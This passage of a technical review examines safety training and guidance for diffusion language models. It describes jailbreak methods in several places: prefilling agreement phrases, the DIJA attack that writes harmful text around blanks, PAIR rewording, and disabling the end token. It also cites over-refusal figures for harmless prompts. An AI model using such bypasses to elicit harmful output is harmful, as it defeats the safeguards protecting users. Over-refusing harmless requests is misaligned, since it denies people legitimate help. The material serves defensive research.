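The developers trained LLaDA's Instruct version on 350,000 preference pairs in a single pass. They collected the pairs internally, removed duplicates and poor samples, used a reward model to select good ones, and replaced some responses with output from more advanced language models. The gains were consistent but mostly modest. Scores rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on the mathematics test GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on the programming test HumanEval, and from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise formatting instructions. On a harder mathematics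 test, the score rose only from 42.2 to 42.6.

The published description of LLaDA-1.5's preference pairs lists writing, dialogue, knowledge questions, reasoning, mathematics and coding as topics, and does not mention harm. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise describes the tuning as covering reasoning, mathematics, code and general alignment tasks. "Alignment" is misleading here, because the four benchmarks under that heading measure instruction following and the quality of chat answers. The only risk mentioned in the LLaDA-1.5 paper's impact statement is that the model may make things up. Some of the 350,000 pairs may have involved harmful requests, but nothing suggests that the developers selected for them, and LLaDA-1.5 resists attacks barely better than LLaDA.

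LLaDA 1.5 shows that preference training works on a diffusion model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether preference training makes such a model safe. Comparing the safety of LLaDA-1.5 with that of a guided model would also provide little evidence about preference training for harmlessness.

### Refusals learned from examples

Most of the safety evidence concerns refusal training, which does not require the log-probabilities of complete answers. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, blanks out parts of the refusals and trains the denoiser to restore them, as with any other training text.

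Ordinary instruction training greatly reduces unsafe responses to undisguised harmful requests. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, gave such requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, to the Base and Instruct versions of LLaDA and Dream. Llama-Guard labelled 86.3% of LLaDA Base's responses unsafe, but only 1.3% of LLaDA Instruct's. For Dream, the rate fell from 66.5% to 1.9%. LLaDA Instruct had no preference training, so imitation alone was enough to make it refuse plain requests. Of LLaDA's safe responses, 97% followed the same pattern of an apology and a statement that it can't help.

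These refusals depend heavily on the first few denoising steps. Wang and colleagues found that the words "sorry" and "can't" most often become the denoiser's top prediction within the first 8% of the steps. When they put a short phrase of agreement at the start of LLaDA Instruct's answer before generation began, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.3% to 93.9%. A refusal signal still appeared at some point during denoising in 98% of the unsafe answers they analysed, but the sampler placed a refusal word in the text in only about 4%.

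Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, found a similar weakness with a different method. They took 150 harmful prompts with harmful answers written by LLaDA Base, revealed the answers one token at a time, and measured how much the trained models' predictions differed from the Base model's. The difference was large at first and shrank quickly, whether they revealed tokens from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Training had changed how LLaDA starts an answer much more than how it continues one. Researchers had already described this pattern in autoregressive models and called it shallow alignment. It may be a bigger problem for a diffusion model, because an attacker who can fill in part of the answer can place harmful text anywhere in it.

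### Stopping wherever harm appears

A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) is Jeung and colleagues' attempt to extend refusals to the whole answer. They take a harmful answer, blank out a random share of its tokens and train the model to predict the end-of-text token at every blank. The share varies from almost none to all of the tokens, so training covers harmful text at every stage of completion. They also train the model to restore the original tokens as usual in safe answers, including safe answers to harmful prompts, so that it doesn't learn to end every text.

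The end-of-text token is a convenient choice because models already use it as padding and produce long runs of it in ordinary answers. Jeung and colleagues also tried an unused symbol, the word "the" and the word "claim" as the signal. These stopped attacks nearly as well, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were between 55 and 61 instead of 63.

The examples come from BeaverTails. Jeung and colleagues report 30,000 of them when describing their experiments, but their appendix describes 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful. By either count, the method uses little data. It also requires no more computation per training step than plain refusal training.

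They compared A2D with three other ways of training on BeaverTails or its companion set of preference pairs. The first used only helpful, safe answers. The second, refusal training, used harmful prompts with full refusals. The third was preference training for safety, which applied VRPO to pairs with a safe preferred answer and a harmful rejected one. All four started from instruction-tuned models. The tests used 160 HarmBench prompts and five attacks, which range from rewording the request to filling in part of the answer. DIJA, the attack designed for diffusion models, supplies an answer with harmful text already written around the blanks. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

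| Additional training | LLaDA, average | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, average | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.2 | 82.9 | 40.2 | 84.4 |
| helpful answers only | 59.3 | 78.8 | 59.2 | 89.4 |
| refusal training | 51.5 | 79.6 | 36.4 | 85.4 |
| preference training (VRPO) | 21.6 | 45.0 | 22.7 | 68.1 |
| A2D | 6.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

A2D does best by a wide margin, with only two successful attacks in 160 prompts (1.3%). The two losses plausibly explain the gap between refusal training and preference training. Refusal training trains the denoiser on fragments of refusals, never on half-finished harmful answers. Preference training estimates the bound for the rejected answer by masking parts of it, then lowers that bound. This makes harmful words less likely when other harmful words surround them, which is the situation DIJA creates.

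This is the best available evidence on preference training for harmlessness in diffusion models, and it is mixed. On LLaDA-1.5, the same pairs lowered the average only from 58.4% to 48.6%, compared with 9.1% for A2D, and Jeung and colleagues don't explain why. On LLaDA with prompts from AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, preference training reached 7.3%, not far from A2D's 2.8%. These results come from one set of training settings and one family of safety data, so other choices could easily give better or worse results. VRPO took about three times as much computation per step as the other methods.

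A2D still protected LLaDA when Jeung and colleagues varied the order in which the model fills its blanks, though not equally well in every case. An attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded between 8.8% and 22.5% of the time, most often with left-to-right order. The DIJA attack never succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. They also built a harder test that uses a harmful answer with only one sentence missing. With A2D, the attack success rate on this test was close to zero for every model, while with every other method it was above 60% for Dream.

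An attacker can try telling the model not to stop. Jeung and colleagues tested this on LLaDA with an attack that disguises requests as ordinary tasks. They added instructions to write as long an answer as possible, or never to produce the end-of-text token. Attack success fell from 17.5% to about 13%, so the instructions didn't help the attacker. However, someone who runs the model isn't limited to prompts and can block the token in the sampler or train the refusals away.

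### What A2D costs, and how it can stop early

General ability barely changed. LLaDA's average over six tests of knowledge and common sense fell from 66.6 to 66.2 and its mathematics average fell from 41.4 to 40.6, while its coding average rose from 32.6 to 35.0. Dream lost 0.8 points on the general tests and 1.3 in mathematics. Plain refusal training did more damage, cutting Dream's mathematics average from 57.2 to 46.9.

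The results on over-refusal are more mixed than Jeung and colleagues suggest. On XSTest, models trained with A2D refused none of the harmless questions, while those given refusal training or preference training refused more than they had before training. Jeung and colleagues also tested the 70 longest prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful. With A2D, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, or about six prompts, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream already refused most of these prompts, and its compliance fell from 14.3% to 12.9%. The A2D models did at least as well as the other trained models in each case, but they still refused some harmless requests.

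Because the model predicts the end-of-text token wherever it detects harm, the probability of that token doubles as an alarm. With an openly harmful request it is high from the first pass. With a disguised one it can stay low while the answer looks innocent, then climb as the text turns harmful. Jeung and colleagues express this as a factorisation. If $h$ is the probability that the current partial text is harmful, the trained model's predictions are roughly

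$$q(\text{end} \mid x_t) \approx h, \qquad q(w \mid x_t) \approx (1-h)\,p_{\text{gen}}(w \mid x_t)$$

for any other token $w$, where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction. In effect, training has built a safety classifier into the denoiser. It scales down all ordinary words by the same factor, so it can end a text but can't pick a safer word. This also supports part of the case for guidance, since it shows that a network can recognise harm in partly blank text early enough to act on it.

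An operator can use the alarm to save time. If the probability at the leftmost blank exceeds a threshold on the first pass, the system refuses without writing anything. On LLaDA-1.5 with A2D, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals on 520 AdvBench prompts six times faster, but the system also refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest questions. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more needless refusals.

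The idea also applies to autoregressive models. Jeung and colleagues trained two of them to stop after a harmful beginning, and the average success rate of four attacks fell from 27.4% to 4.1% on Qwen-2.5 and from 33.8% to 15.0% on Llama-3.1.

### Refusing in the middle of an answer

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) proposes MOSA, a training method that tries to make a refusal appear between the 20th and 60th tokens of the answer. If an attack gets the model to begin answering helpfully, the refusal should then cut the answer short. Each refusal sentence in the training set ends with an end-of-sentence token.

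At each training step, MOSA takes one stock refusal and one stock harmful continuation. It slides each sentence along the window, adds up the denoiser's log-probabilities for the sentence's words at each placement, and keeps the highest total. The reward is the refusal's total minus the harmful sentence's, with the usual KL penalty. Because the totals use the denoiser's predictions at individual positions, MOSA doesn't have to estimate the probability of a whole answer. It belongs with refusal training because its target is a fixed set of refusals and no person or reward model provides judgments. Xie and colleagues call it reinforcement learning, and it does share the form of preference training.

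LLaDA Instruct was trained with MOSA on 3,000 harmful questions, which took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors, and then tested with eight attacks that use only the prompt. On AdvBench, the attacks succeeded against the original model 73% of the time on average, according to the paper's own judge. Training the same way on the first tokens of the answer lowered this rate to 30%, and MOSA lowered it to 7%. HarmBench gave similar results. The most successful attacks against MOSA, at up to about 15%, wrapped the request in a metaphor or spread it over an innocent-looking conversation. The model's score fell from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval. Neither test would detect needless refusals, which training on harmful questions alone could cause.

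Xie and colleagues' reason for choosing the middle is open to dispute. They inserted a phrase into LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions and found that the later the phrase appeared, the more often the answer was harmful. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. In their test, 93.9% of answers were unsafe when a phrase of agreement was placed at the start, compared with 29.7% when it was placed three-quarters of the way through. The most likely explanation is the difference in wording. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase throughout, while Xie and colleagues used expressions of agreement at the start and phrases that continue a set of instructions later on. A phrase that implies earlier steps may be more effective at eliciting harmful answers than one that expresses agreement. The disagreement affects the claim that the middle matters most, but not MOSA's results.

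Xie and colleagues also argue that attackers can hardly reach the middle of an answer, because in practice LLaDA fills its blanks roughly from left to right. When they optimised prompts to force a chosen phrase, they succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the 30th. This difficulty helps protect a service that accepts only prompts, but it doesn't protect against DIJA, which writes directly into the middle of the answer and was not among the eight attacks.

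Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) show in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* that a single token of agreement at an intermediate step can steer the remaining passes towards a harmful answer. They therefore train the model to take partly written answers that contain such tokens and finish them safely. The model has to write its way back to a safe response, rather than end the text as in A2D. A masked model normally keeps the unwanted token, so the rest of the answer has to make sense around it. Yamabe and Sakuma report that this training significantly reduces the vulnerability with minimal effect on ordinary tasks, and that it also helps against conventional jailbreaks.

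### DiffusionGemma's inherited safety

Google DeepMind took another route to a safe diffusion model by starting from an autoregressive model that had already had its safety training. It began with the released weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which had finished post-training (the instruction and reinforcement learning stages that follow pre-training). Two further stages turned this model into DiffusionGemma, using less than 10% of the tokens used to train Gemma 4.

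The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learned to denoise whole blocks. The second combined reinforcement learning with distillation, which here means training the model to write in a few passes what had previously taken many. The model generated answers using many passes, and each update both raised the expected reward and reduced the number of passes needed. This stage quadrupled the number of tokens per pass, added 10 points to the average score on two tests of science and programming, and made answers nearly half as long.

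Google DeepMind adapted the data for the second stage from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning. The training targets it gives as examples include helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following, but not harmlessness. Any refusal behavior DiffusionGemma has may come largely from Gemma 4. The conversion may have weakened that behavior, as it did other abilities. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the score fell from 88.3% to 69.1%. None of the 20 benchmarks in the technical report's main comparison tests safety.

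Google's model card for DiffusionGemma reports that the model went through the same safety evaluations as the company's proprietary Gemini models, with both automated and human testing. The evaluations covered child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Testers switched off all safety filters to see how the model itself behaves, and the card reports "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals.

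Testing without filters is the right choice for a model that anyone can run without them. But the card gives no violation rates or prompt counts, and it doesn't mention DIJA or any other attack. It also compares DiffusionGemma with the older Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 4, so the results don't show whether the change to diffusion weakened the inherited refusals. The card describes results "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, which suggests that at least some of the wording came from the card for the Gemma 4 family.

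Outside researchers could fill much of this gap. DiffusionGemma's weights still work in left-to-right mode, so they could run the same harmful prompts in both modes to see whether the model refuses less often when it writes by diffusion. Running the prompts on Gemma 4 as well would show how much the extra training changed refusals.

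## Guidance by a classifier or reward model

Image generators have used guidance since about 2021. To such a system, a picture is a grid of numbers. At each step, a classifier estimates the probability that the noisy picture has some desired property $y$, and the gradient of its estimate gives the small change to each number that would raise this probability fastest. The sampler adds that gradient to the denoiser's own correction:

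$$\nabla \log p^{\gamma}(x_s \mid x_t, y) = \nabla \log p(x_s \mid x_t) + \gamma\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_s).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. *ASCG* (2026) uses this idea for safety, with a classifier applied to partly generated pictures. The classifier's gradient steers each picture away from harmful content, but only at selected steps and in selected regions, so harmless parts change little.

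Text is made of discrete tokens, so the sampler can't move a word slightly from "kill" toward "hug". It can only keep a token or swap it for another. Some early text diffusion models avoided this problem by adding noise to continuous representations of words, but discrete models such as LLaDA and DiffusionGemma need a different guidance rule.

### A rule for tokens

Schiff and colleagues multiply probabilities instead of adding gradients. With safety as the desired property, the guided probability of putting token $w$ at a given position is

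$$p^{\gamma}(w \mid x_t, \text{safe}) = \frac{p(w \mid x_t)\;p(\text{safe} \mid w, x_t)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{w'} p(w' \mid x_t)\;p(\text{safe} \mid w', x_t)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $p(\text{safe} \mid w, x_t)$ is the classifier's estimate when $w$ goes into that position and the rest of the text stays as it is. Schiff and colleagues train the classifier on noised examples because it has to score unfinished text. If the estimate is accurate, its logarithm is the soft value when $a = 1$ and the reward is $\log p(\text{safe} \mid x_0)$.

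Suppose the denoiser offers three candidates for one position:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a safe text | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Guided, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Guided, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the products are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.16, and dividing each by their total of 0.53 gives the third row. Stronger guidance almost eliminates A. It also raises the odds of B over C from 1.5 to 2.1, although the classifier scores the two almost equally. A high $\gamma$ amplifies small differences in the classifier's scores, whether or not they are meaningful.

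In masked diffusion, the candidates for each position include leaving it masked, so guidance can delay filling a risky position as well as change which token fills it.

The rule is expensive to apply exactly, because the classifier has to judge every candidate token at every position. For a block of 256 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means 12.8 million classifier runs on each pass. Schiff and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut. A classifier receives each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1, and as a function of those numbers it does have a gradient, even though the values in between correspond to no text. If $\tilde{x}$ is the current text with one token swapped, then

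$$\log p(\text{safe} \mid \tilde{x}) \approx \log p(\text{safe} \mid x_t) + (\tilde{x} - x_t)^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(\text{safe} \mid x_t).$$

One forward and one backward run of the classifier now give an estimate for every possible swap. These estimates lose accuracy because the formula extends the slope measured at the current text across a whole change of word. They may be furthest off for the words that change the meaning most.

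### Guidance without a classifier

Bayes' rule gives a way to drop the classifier. For a fixed $x_t$, the probability that a text is safe given $w$ is proportional to $p(w \mid x_t, \text{safe})/p(w \mid x_t)$, so the guided distribution becomes

$$p^{\gamma}(w \mid x_t, \text{safe}) \propto p(w \mid x_t, \text{safe})^{\gamma}\;p(w \mid x_t)^{1-\gamma}.$$

This method, classifier-free guidance, compares two predictions from the denoiser, one made with the label "safe" and one without. At $\gamma = 1$ the sampler uses the labelled prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates how that prediction differs from the unlabelled one. In the example, at $\gamma = 3$, a labelled prediction of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30 leads to the same 0.01, 0.67 and 0.31 as before.

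Schiff and colleagues get both predictions from one network by training it on labelled examples and hiding the label at random. An operator with a finished checkpoint can't do that without retraining. If the model follows instructions, a request for a safe answer might replace the label, since other researchers have used an equivalent formula to make autoregressive models follow their prompts more closely. However, an attacker's prompt would compete with that request. Each guided pass runs the denoiser twice, and *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) investigates when masked diffusion language models can do without guidance.

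### Several positions at once

Both versions of guidance treat each position separately, although harm usually depends on several words together. Schiff and colleagues assume that the guided tokens are independent given the current text, which avoids weighing every combination of tokens. *CtrlDiff* (Huang and Tang, 2025) makes the same assumption within each block and calls it reasonable because the model fills the block in parallel anyway.

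A two-token example shows how guidance can fail. Each position holds x or y with equal probability, and only "x x" is harmful. While the other position is blank, choosing x leads to a safe text half the time, and choosing y always does. Guidance at $\gamma = 1$ therefore lowers the probability of x from 1/2 to 1/3 at each position. If the sampler fills both positions in the same pass, it still produces "x x" with probability 1/9.

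| Text | No guidance | Both at once, $\gamma = 1$ | Both at once, $\gamma = 3$ | One after the other, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x x (harmful) | 25% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| x y | 25% | 22% | 10% | 33% |
| y x | 25% | 22% | 10% | 33% |
| y y | 25% | 44% | 79% | 33% |

Filling the positions one at a time removes the problem. After an x, the classifier gives a second x a safety probability of zero, and after a y, either token is safe. The three safe texts then come out equally often, which is exactly the base distribution with the harmful text removed. Raising $\gamma$ instead works less well. It reduces harmful output to about 1%, but most of the output becomes "y y" and the other two harmless texts become rare.

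Guiding several positions at once works even less well when the harmful phrase is longer. Suppose a text is harmful only if five positions all hold x. A text with x at one of those positions is still safe 15 times out of 16, so the classifier barely lowers the probability of x at each position. Guiding all five at once reduces the share of harmful texts only from 3.1% to 2.7%, while filling them one at a time again reduces it to zero.

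So the more tokens a model writes per pass, the less a position-by-position classifier can prevent. Training doesn't necessarily fix this problem. A denoiser trained only on the three safe texts would also predict x with probability 1/3 at each blank, and so write "x x" 11% of the time in a single pass. Reinforcement learning could do better if it scored the fast sampler's output, since the model could then learn, for instance, to always put y first. A cautious sampler, such as DiffusionGemma's, which has an entropy limit, helps both guidance and training.

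Huang and Tang's experiments suggest that the assumption does little damage when the goal is an overall tone. They guided their model, which writes in blocks of varying length, towards positive or negative sentiment, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. At $\gamma = 1$, human judges found the intended sentiment in 84.9% of the texts, compared with 87.1% and 74.6% for two models that researchers had trained for control. Increasing the strength brought diminishing returns:

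| $\gamma$ | Intended sentiment (classifier) | Perplexity | Fluency (human, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 30.6 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 35.2 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 43.9 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 56.7 | 3.89 |

Going from 1 to 3 gained about six points of accuracy but raised perplexity by about 60%, and almost one text in ten still missed the target. Sentiment is also an easy case for this kind of guidance because it builds up over many words, each of which the classifier can score more or less separately, while a harmful answer may depend on one particular combination of words. One published sample, a continuation of "Once upon a time" guided towards negative sentiment, is a string of invented atrocities. Guidance can raise a classifier's score in this way, by piling up extreme words.

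### Choosing among drafts

Another way to avoid the independence problem is to score whole texts. The simplest version is best-of-$N$, in which the model writes $N$ complete answers, a reward model or classifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This works with any score, needs no gradient, and accounts for how words combine.

How well best-of-$N$ works depends on how often the model writes an acceptable answer. With a perfect classifier, the chosen answer is harmful only when all $N$ are. If 30% of answers are harmful, the best of four is harmful 0.8% of the time. If an attack raises that rate to 99%, the best of eight is still harmful 92% of the time. Best-of-$N$ also finishes every draft, including those that went wrong early.

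Feynman–Kac steering drops bad drafts along the way. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows for a masked model:

1. Start $k$ drafts, each a block of blanks.
2. Run some denoising passes on every draft.
3. Fill the remaining blanks of each draft in one go, score these trial completions, and then discard them.
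4. Give each draft the weight $e^{\lambda(r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}})}$, where the two $r$ values are its current score and its score at the previous check.
5. Draw $k$ drafts with replacement in proportion to the weights, so that promising drafts multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the texts are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

The strength $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/a$ in the reward-tilted distribution. In the earlier example, partial texts A and B had exponentiated soft values of 1 and 0.481. If two of four drafts have reached A and two have reached B, resampling leaves on average 2.7 copies of A and 1.3 of B. B's share is then 32.5%, the same as under exact guidance.

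Over a whole run, everything except the final reward cancels, as in exact guidance. As $k$ grows, the drafts left after the last resampling therefore approach the tilted distribution, even if the intermediate scores are poor. But poor scores waste drafts, which matters more when $k$ is only four or eight.

Singhal and colleagues tested this on toxicity, with MDLM as the generator. They steered *towards* toxic text, as a way of looking for rare failures before release. The model continued 15 neutral openings 20 times each, with three random seeds, and they kept the first 50 tokens. It used 1,000 passes, with a check every 20. A second classifier, which played no part in the steering, also labelled the results:

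| Method | Toxic, by the steering classifier | Toxic, by the held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Best of 8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Feynman–Kac, 4 drafts | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| Feynman–Kac, 8 drafts | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| Feynman–Kac, 8 drafts, more trial completions | 64.7% | 51.7% |

MDLM rarely produces toxic text on these prompts, so steering away from toxicity would have been too easy a test. Steering toward it is more like getting safe answers from a model under attack, because in both cases the desired output is rare. Toxic text made up 0.3% of the original output. Best-of-8 found little of it, while Feynman–Kac steering with the same number of drafts produced it about half the time. Perplexity stayed at or below its original level. If a safety classifier were as reliable on an attacked model's answers as the toxicity classifier was here, steering could recover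 many safe answers that best-of-$N$ would miss.

The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that condition. Using sixteen trial completions per check instead of four raised the steering classifier's figure by 11 points but the held-out classifier's by only 3, which could be chance with 900 texts per method. Some of the extra gain probably came from exploiting quirks of the steering classifier. The number of passes also limits how many checks are possible. MDLM's run included 50, but a model that finishes a block in about a dozen passes allows a dozen at most.

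Singhal and colleagues also compared steering with preference training, though for images rather than language. On a test of how faithfully pictures follow their prompts, the image model SDXL scored 0.557. A version trained with DPO scored 0.581, and the original with Feynman–Kac steering and four drafts scored 0.649. Steering the DPO version gave the highest score, 0.676. The test didn't measure safety, but the results suggest that guidance can add to the gains from preference training as well as serve as an alternative to it.

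### Rewriting a finished draft

Feynman–Kac steering goes from blanks to text only once, so it can't recover a good draft that it dropped early. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds repeated rounds using particle Gibbs. The model first writes one ordinary answer and stores every intermediate state. In the next round it writes $k$ drafts with the usual copying and dropping, except that one of them replays the stored run and can't be dropped. The other drafts can branch off from it at any check. The sampler then picks one of the $k$ finished texts, with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, and stores its run for the next round.

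If the scores for partial texts are exact and there are at least two drafts, the distribution of outputs approaches the tilted distribution as the rounds continue. An operator can therefore get closer to the target by running more rounds, which takes more time but no more memory. The system can also stop as soon as an answer scores above a threshold, so easy prompts need little extra work.

The method doesn't suit small compute budgets. Dang and colleagues repeated the test of steering MDLM towards toxicity with 128-token texts. With 16 drafts in total, one round of 16 succeeded 81.3% of the time and eight rounds of two only 15.7%. With 64 drafts, the success rate was between 96% and 98% however they were divided into rounds. More computation didn't always help. When the goal was grammatical text, a single round of 16 drafts scored 87.3%, but a single round of 256 scored 78.7%. Dang and colleagues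 describe diminishing returns, but these wouldn't explain a drop in the score.

Their clearest gains came on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, where they guided LLaDA's Instruct version with a reward model that specialises in checking partial solutions. The early-stopping version of the method reached 90.07% with an average of 2.9 drafts per question, and 94.47% with 24.8. Preference training had brought LLaDA-1.5 to 83.3% on the same benchmark. The comparison isn't fair, because the settings differ and a specialised mathematics checker is a large advantage. But the results do show that guidance can bring an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model to high accuracy when the reward model is good at judging unfinished work.

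### Judging half-written text

Every method so far except best-of-$N$ has to score a text before it is complete. This is difficult partly because even a perfect classifier can't determine how the blanks will be filled. In the two-token example, the correct score for an x followed by a blank is 50%. Guidance can still work perfectly with such a score, as long as it is accurate and the sampler runs the classifier again after filling in the next token.

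This uncertainty is a bigger problem for selection methods, because they have no basis for choosing between drafts with similar prospects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the final reward is hard to predict from most partial runs. When good outputs are rare, most drafts therefore go in the wrong direction before scoring can correct them. To address this, they train a small network on scored drafts to shift the denoiser's token probabilities in advance. In a test on MDLM with 48 drafts in total for each method, perplexity was 29.8 with the small network and 36.7 with Feynman–Kac steering, compared with 104.4 for unguided text. The network also nearly doubled a grammar score, but that comparison is uneven because only the network's reward included grammar. The output became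 somewhat more repetitive. The method is partly guidance and partly training, since the language model's weights stay fixed but an operator has to retrain the small network for each new reward.

Another obstacle is that ordinary classifiers are trained on complete texts. Trial completions work around this, but Singhal et al. and Dang et al. both fill all the remaining blanks in a single pass to save time. Early in generation, the classifier therefore has to judge completions full of combinations like "Los York".

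The toxicity experiments show how much this matters. Singhal and colleagues added noise to texts, had the generator try to restore them, and fine-tuned the toxicity classifier on the results. On SSD-LM, an older model that adds noise to continuous word scores, this raised the share of toxic texts with eight drafts from 25.0% to 39.0%, or from 29.7% to 38.0% as measured by the held-out classifier. Dang and colleagues instead changed how the trial completions are made, replacing random completions with likely ones found by beam search. In a test on MDLM with 16 drafts of 50 tokens each, this raised the share of toxic texts from 26.8% to 78.8%, compared with 11.4% for best-of-16. Likely completions give a biased picture of what the model might write, but their scores fluctuate much less from one check to the next.

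Those results support the premise that a classifier can judge half-written text early enough to change the outcome, at least for toxicity in short continuations. A classifier can often recognize an insult from a word or two, but dangerous instructions may contain no suspicious words, so it has to judge them by how their parts fit together.

There is less evidence on harmful requests. The alarm built into Jeung and colleagues' A2D can miss a disguised request until the answer itself turns harmful. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also relies on an early judgment. After the model has written its first block, a very small classifier averages the network's internal activations over the filled positions and estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe. If that probability is above a threshold, the system blanks out part of the text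 and rewrites it. To save time, it checks only once, so it would miss an answer that turns harmful later.

Masked diffusion may provide better classifiers for unfinished text, because gaps are normal input for a masked model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) builds a moderation model this way and switches between scoring the prompt and scoring the response by changing which tokens it masks. In principle, such a model could also score a half-written answer without a trial completion. It would need training on the kinds of gaps the sampler leaves, because a model that fills its most confident positions first doesn't leave gaps at random.

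### Models that can revise

Detecting unsafe text late is less of a problem if the sampler can still change the text. This is the main reason Schiff and colleagues favour uniform-state models for guidance. Suppose a fast pass has produced the unsafe text "x x". A masked model normally has to keep it. In a uniform-state model, the classifier scores possible replacements on the next pass, and changing either token to y would make the text safe. Guidance therefore raises the probability of y at both positions. Because the two positions are still sampled independently, the result is often "y y", which is safe but changes one more token than necessary.

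Schiff and colleagues ran their guidance experiments on DNA, molecules and images, and none on language. For DNA, they used classifier-free guidance to generate sequences typical of a chosen species, and a separate classifier checked the result. The table gives its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect control:

| Model | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
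| Masked diffusion (MDLM) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Uniform-state diffusion (UDLM) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Only the uniform-state model kept improving as the guidance grew stronger, but its sequences also became less realistic. A network trained to tell them from real DNA scored 0.52 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.87 at $\gamma = 3$, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When classifier guidance steered molecules towards a large number of rings, the uniform-state model produced 897 valid structures out of 1,024 and the masked model produced 113. The image results were mixed. With 1,000 passes and guidance, the masked model made better pictures, but the uniform-state model lost less quality with fewer passes, which matters for a fast guided model. When Schiff and colleagues cut the number of passes from 1,024 to 128, the masked model's error score (lower is better) rose from 27.9 to 64.1,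 while the uniform-state model's rose from 26.7 to 30.5.

Whether these advantages carry over to language is uncertain. The DNA data has a vocabulary of 12 symbols, the molecules 40 and the images 256. On two collections of English text with a vocabulary of about 30,000, the uniform-state model had a higher, and so worse, perplexity than the masked one (31.3 against 27.0, and 27.3 against 24.9). Schiff and colleagues suggest that uniform noise becomes harder to undo as the vocabulary grows. Later uniform-state models such as Duo have narrowed the gap.

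Dang and colleagues provide evidence from language, though for remasking rather than uniform noise. They repeated their 16-draft toxicity test with a sampler that can return filled positions to blank. Success rose from 26.8% to 84.8% with random trial completions, and from 78.8% to 91.1% with likely ones. This sampler generally writes better text, which may account for some of the gain. Still, revision helped most where the verdicts on unfinished text were noisiest. A masked model with remasking may therefore get much of the benefit that Schiff and colleagues expect from uniform-state diffusion.

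## Guidance from unsafe examples and from the model's hidden states

Classifier and reward guidance need a network trained to score text, so an operator who wants to forbid something new has to find or train a network that recognises it. Other safety methods for diffusion models avoid most of this work. They correct a single draft while the model writes it, using either a collection of texts to avoid or the model's hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer computes for each position. This takes much less computation than writing eight drafts and keeping the best. But without a reward model nothing scores the finished answer, so the operator doesn't find out whether the correction worked.

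### Subtracting the unsafe prediction

Yusuf, Jiang and Park presented the Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It adapts a method that Kim and colleagues had published a year earlier for image generators. Suppose someone divides the training texts into safe and unsafe ones. Given a partial text, let $\pi$ be the probability that the finished text is one of the unsafe ones. The denoiser's prediction for any position is then a weighted average of two others:

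$$\text{data} = (1-\pi)\,\text{safe} + \pi\,\text{unsafe}.$$

Here "data" is the ordinary prediction, "safe" is what a denoiser would predict if it had seen only the safe texts, and "unsafe" is the same for the unsafe texts. Solving for the safe prediction gives

$$\text{safe} = \text{data} + \beta\,(\text{data} - \text{unsafe}), \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is the odds that the text will turn out unsafe. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their probabilities in unsafe texts are 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta = 0.5$. The safe probability of the first token is $0.4 + 0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.8) = 0.2$, and that of the second is 0.8.

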